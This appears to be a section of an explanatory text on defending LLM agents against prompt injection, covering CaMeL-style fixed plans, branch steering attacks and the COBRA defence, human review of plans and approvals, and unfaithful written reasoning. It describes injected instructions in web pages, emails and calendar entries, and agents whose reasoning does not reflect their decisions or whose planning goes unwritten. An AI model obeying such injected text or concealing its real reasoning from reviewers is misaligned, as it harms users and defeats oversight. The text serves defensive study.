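One reason to make an agent plan early is security. A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text. In an attack called prompt injection, someone puts text in a web page or an email that the model treats as instructions. A step-by-step agent is exposed to this attack every time it reads something, because whatever it reads can affect what it does next.

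*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. One of the paper's six patterns is plan-then-execute. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent commits to two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email a named address. A malicious calendar entry can change what the email says, but it can't add a third call or change the address.

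In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns values that the program uses. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the system also labels each value with its origin and checks the labels at every tool call, for instance to stop private data from going to a stranger.

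*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states the guarantee formally. As long as the plan is fixed, an injection cannot introduce a new call, but it can corrupt an answer that later steps rely on. The labels don't prevent every leak either, because if the program branches on an answer, the branch it takes can reveal something about private data even when no labelled value leaves the system.

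### Forty branches for one task

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates a computer from a fixed plan, even though nobody can say in advance exactly where a button will be on the screen. Its planner writes a complete program before seeing the screen. The program repeatedly queries a quarantined vision model about what is visible, checks a prediction such as "a cookie banner is showing", and branches on the result.

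This is a contingent plan, and it is much bigger than the ones CaMeL writes for simpler tools:

| Average per plan | Email, banking and travel tools | Computer screen |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 5 | 41 |
| Branches | 4 | 40 |

About half of each computer-use plan never runs, but the plans have avoided the exponential growth that makes contingent plans impractical. Forty yes-or-no branches in a row allow about a trillion paths, and a tree would have to include each one separately. A program needs only a few lines per branch because the paths rejoin. After closing a cookie banner, for example, the agent continues as it would have if no banner had appeared. The graph for Tiger was small for the same reason.

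Agents with fixed plans complete fewer tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work, an unprotected agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 tasks that a program could check. The version with fixed plans solved 31 of these (28%) at the first attempt, and 62 (57%) if one success in five attempts was enough. The paper's summary gives the second figure, which assumes that something can recognise the successful attempt and that the failed attempts do no harm. The latter is hard to accept for an agent that sends messages or deletes files. The unprotected agent was limited to 15 steps, which kept its overall score at 37.7%, compared with its published score of 58.1%.

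Foerster and colleagues also report a 19% improvement for UI-TARS, a small open model. However, the protected version had three attempts at each task while the unprotected version had one, and it followed fixed plans written by a far larger model. On the first attempt, the protected version solved 51 of 339 tasks and the unprotected version solved about 60.

They then compared CaMeL with Fides, a related design that calls the planner again before every step but hides the tool results from it. On 60 tasks, Fides solved 20 at the first attempt and CaMeL solved 25. With five attempts, Fides solved 40 and CaMeL 39. Replanning without the tool results did not measurably improve performance here, and Fides used about 30 times as much text as the unprotected agent, while CaMeL used about twice as much.

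### Choosing among approved branches

Unlike a simple list of steps, a plan with branches lets whoever controls what the agent sees influence which branch it takes, even though every branch was in the plan from the start. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for it in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. The attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a step-by-step agent and only slightly less often, 89.5% of the time, against one with a fixed plan.

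Before the agent reads anything, their defence, COBRA, limits which sites each branch may contact and, where a description of the site is available, which operations the branch may perform and with what values. A separate program enforces these limits on every outgoing request, as a shield does for a planner. None of the 199 attacks in the benchmark then succeeded, and the agent kept 97% of the performance of the fixed-plan agent without the limits, though it would have lost more compared with an ordinary agent.

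An attack counted as successful only if the harmful action broke the limits in force, so the zero doesn't cover manipulation that stayed within them. Zingrillo and colleagues also wrote these attacks themselves to test particular parts of COBRA. The 3/n rule for runs without a failure doesn't apply, because a real attacker does not draw attacks at random from a benchmark. In their more independent tests, on four published benchmarks, COBRA blocked all 1,259 attacks within its stated scope, and another 53 fell outside it.

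### Work that nobody can plan before reading

How much an agent loses by fixing its plan in advance depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss ten applications but don't measure completion rates. An email assistant loses little, because its choice of tools rarely needs to depend on what a message says. A file-management assistant may be unable to fix a plan in advance, because its next command often depends on the output of the last one. A database agent can write one query in advance, but it can't then improve the query if the results don't answer the question.

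Debugging is harder still because, as *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) observes, each attempted fix changes what the next failure looks like, so replanning is part of the task. The paper concludes that branches written in advance are not a complete solution and that replanning itself must be made secure. The limits on the agent must then change along with the plan, which gives an attacker a second target.

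*SecPO* (2026) leaves the agent free to replan and trains the model to ignore injected instructions. In one of its examples, a user wants to replace the running shoes bought that day if they are rated below 4.0. The agent finds that they are rated 3.2, searches for another pair, and buys one rated 4.4 for $80.49. A program with one branch could handle much of this task. The trained model completed 43 of 60 tasks on AgentDyn, the same number as before the training. According to *StepGuard* (2026), AgentDyn includes helpful instructions from third parties, which an agent with a fixed plan would have to ignore along with the harmful ones. The training made attacks much less successful, but it can't rule them out the way a fixed plan rules out extra calls.

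*ActGuard* (2026) falls between deciding one step at a time and planning ahead. At each step, the agent gives one action and names the tools it might use next. If the next action uses a different tool, an audit examines why before the action runs, and can stop it. This is a small version of checking old forecasts against events. The forecast covers only one step and omits the details of the tool call because they depend on a result that has not yet arrived.

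### What people do with a plan

Several of these designs, and proposals such as Drexler's open agency model, rely on people to read a plan and object if they see a problem. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well that works by having 248 people supervise an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo through six simulated errands. Some could edit the plan, some could correct each action as the agent worked, some could do both, and some could only watch. Experts had rated three of the plans as flawed and three as sound.

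Here are the results for the 63 people who only watched. The trust column gives the share who believed the plan could produce a correct outcome.

| Errand | Plan | Trusted the plan | Outcome correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency, two transactions | flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | sound | 94% | 95% |
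| Book a return flight | sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | sound | 81% | 6% |

Trust hardly changed while the success rate went from almost zero to almost 100%. He et al. conclude that plausible plans mislead people, and the currency task supports this. Nine in ten people trusted the plan for that task, but it combined two transactions into one step, and the agent omitted one of them every time.

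Their measure is less convincing for the credit card errand. It counts anyone who trusted that plan as mistaken, yet the plan worked 78% of the time. The trip to Japan shows a different problem. The plan was sound, but the agent then picked an itinerary that did not match the request, which even a careful reading of the plan would not have revealed. Across all the groups, about a third of the errands with a top-rated plan still ended with the wrong result.

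Letting people edit the plan or correct individual actions had mixed effects, and neither made a significant difference to success over all six errands. Editing the plan raised success on the currency errand from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also damaged plans that had been fine, and on the alarm errand, success was 75% instead of 95% among those who edited the plan and then let the agent carry it out without further help. Correcting individual actions raised success on the trip errand from 6% to 23%. One participant said they left most of the plans unchanged because "they looked fine".

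The participants were paid online workers with no money of their own at stake, and the model is several generations old. The participants could not return to the plan once execution began, so the study does not cover people who revise a plan as results come in.

### What people do with a stream of approvals

The alternative is for the user to approve each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports a 93% approval rate.

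You can't tell a careful reviewer from a careless one by that number. If 7% of the requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 93% of them, but so would someone who rejected 7% at random and let through 93% of the bad ones. To tell the two apart, somebody has to judge the requests independently and check which ones people refused.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent approve all its own actions about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to move from checking every action to watching and stepping in, as people do with most things that replan quickly.

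The study measured users' behavior without judging whether their decisions were right, so it doesn't establish how many harmful actions got through in either mode or how many interruptions were necessary. Anthropic notes that since manual approval is the default, part of the change may just be people adjusting the settings to their preferences. Its other data set, from customers who build their own agents, contains individual actions that Anthropic could not link into longer sequences, so a fault like the endlessly postponed harvest could not be detected there.

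Anthropic argues that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the approval fatigue it describes is a reason to take the point seriously. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that the agent's auto mode is better than asking people to click to approve actions every few steps, but he points out that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of the cases under discussion.

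### Written reasoning as a record of planning

A step-by-step agent usually writes some reasoning before it acts, but a reviewer can't rely on this text the way they could rely on a planner's log. A POMCP planner's logged values determine its action, so a reviewer can redo the arithmetic. A language model generates both the reasoning and the action with the same network, and nothing forces the action to follow from the reasoning.

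*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which a biased prompt led models to produce plausible explanations that did not reflect how they had reached their answers. The survey reports that people increasingly use written reasoning as an audit log for agents, and warns that such audits are unsound if the reasoning does not match the underlying computation. An attacker could exploit this mismatch by steering an agent to a chosen conclusion while its reasoning still looks coherent.

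*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats this as a defect to measure and reduce. Anyone who offers written reasoning as evidence should first test whether it represents the model's decision process. One way is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same under every alteration, it can't have depended on the text. Developers can also penalise a model during training when its answers stay the same after its reasoning is corrupted. A faithful record may still contain bad reasoning. For example, the Tiger planner that counted every sound twice would have logged its wrong belief accurately.

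The Crafter experiments give a reason to expect written plans to become less complete. When Paglieri and colleagues penalized the agent for writing longer plans, it wrote less and played almost as well. They suggest that the agent had learned to do some of its planning without writing it down. Developers who pay for every word have a similar incentive to shorten the reasoning. Even apart from any unwritten planning, the agent's written plans were a poor guide to what it would do. The trained agent carried out only 20% of them, according to a language model that judged the logs.

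Some of the designs in this section produce a better record because the text the model writes determines the action. The interpreter runs a CaMeL program as written, so a reviewer who reads it knows every call the agent can make, though not which branch it will take. WebDreamer always performs the action with the highest average rating, so a reviewer can see from its log why it chose one click over another, even if nobody knows why the model rated a predicted page at 0.5. An ordinary step-by-step agent has no such program or ratings, but the surrounding software can still record each tool call and its result without relying on the model's account of what it did.
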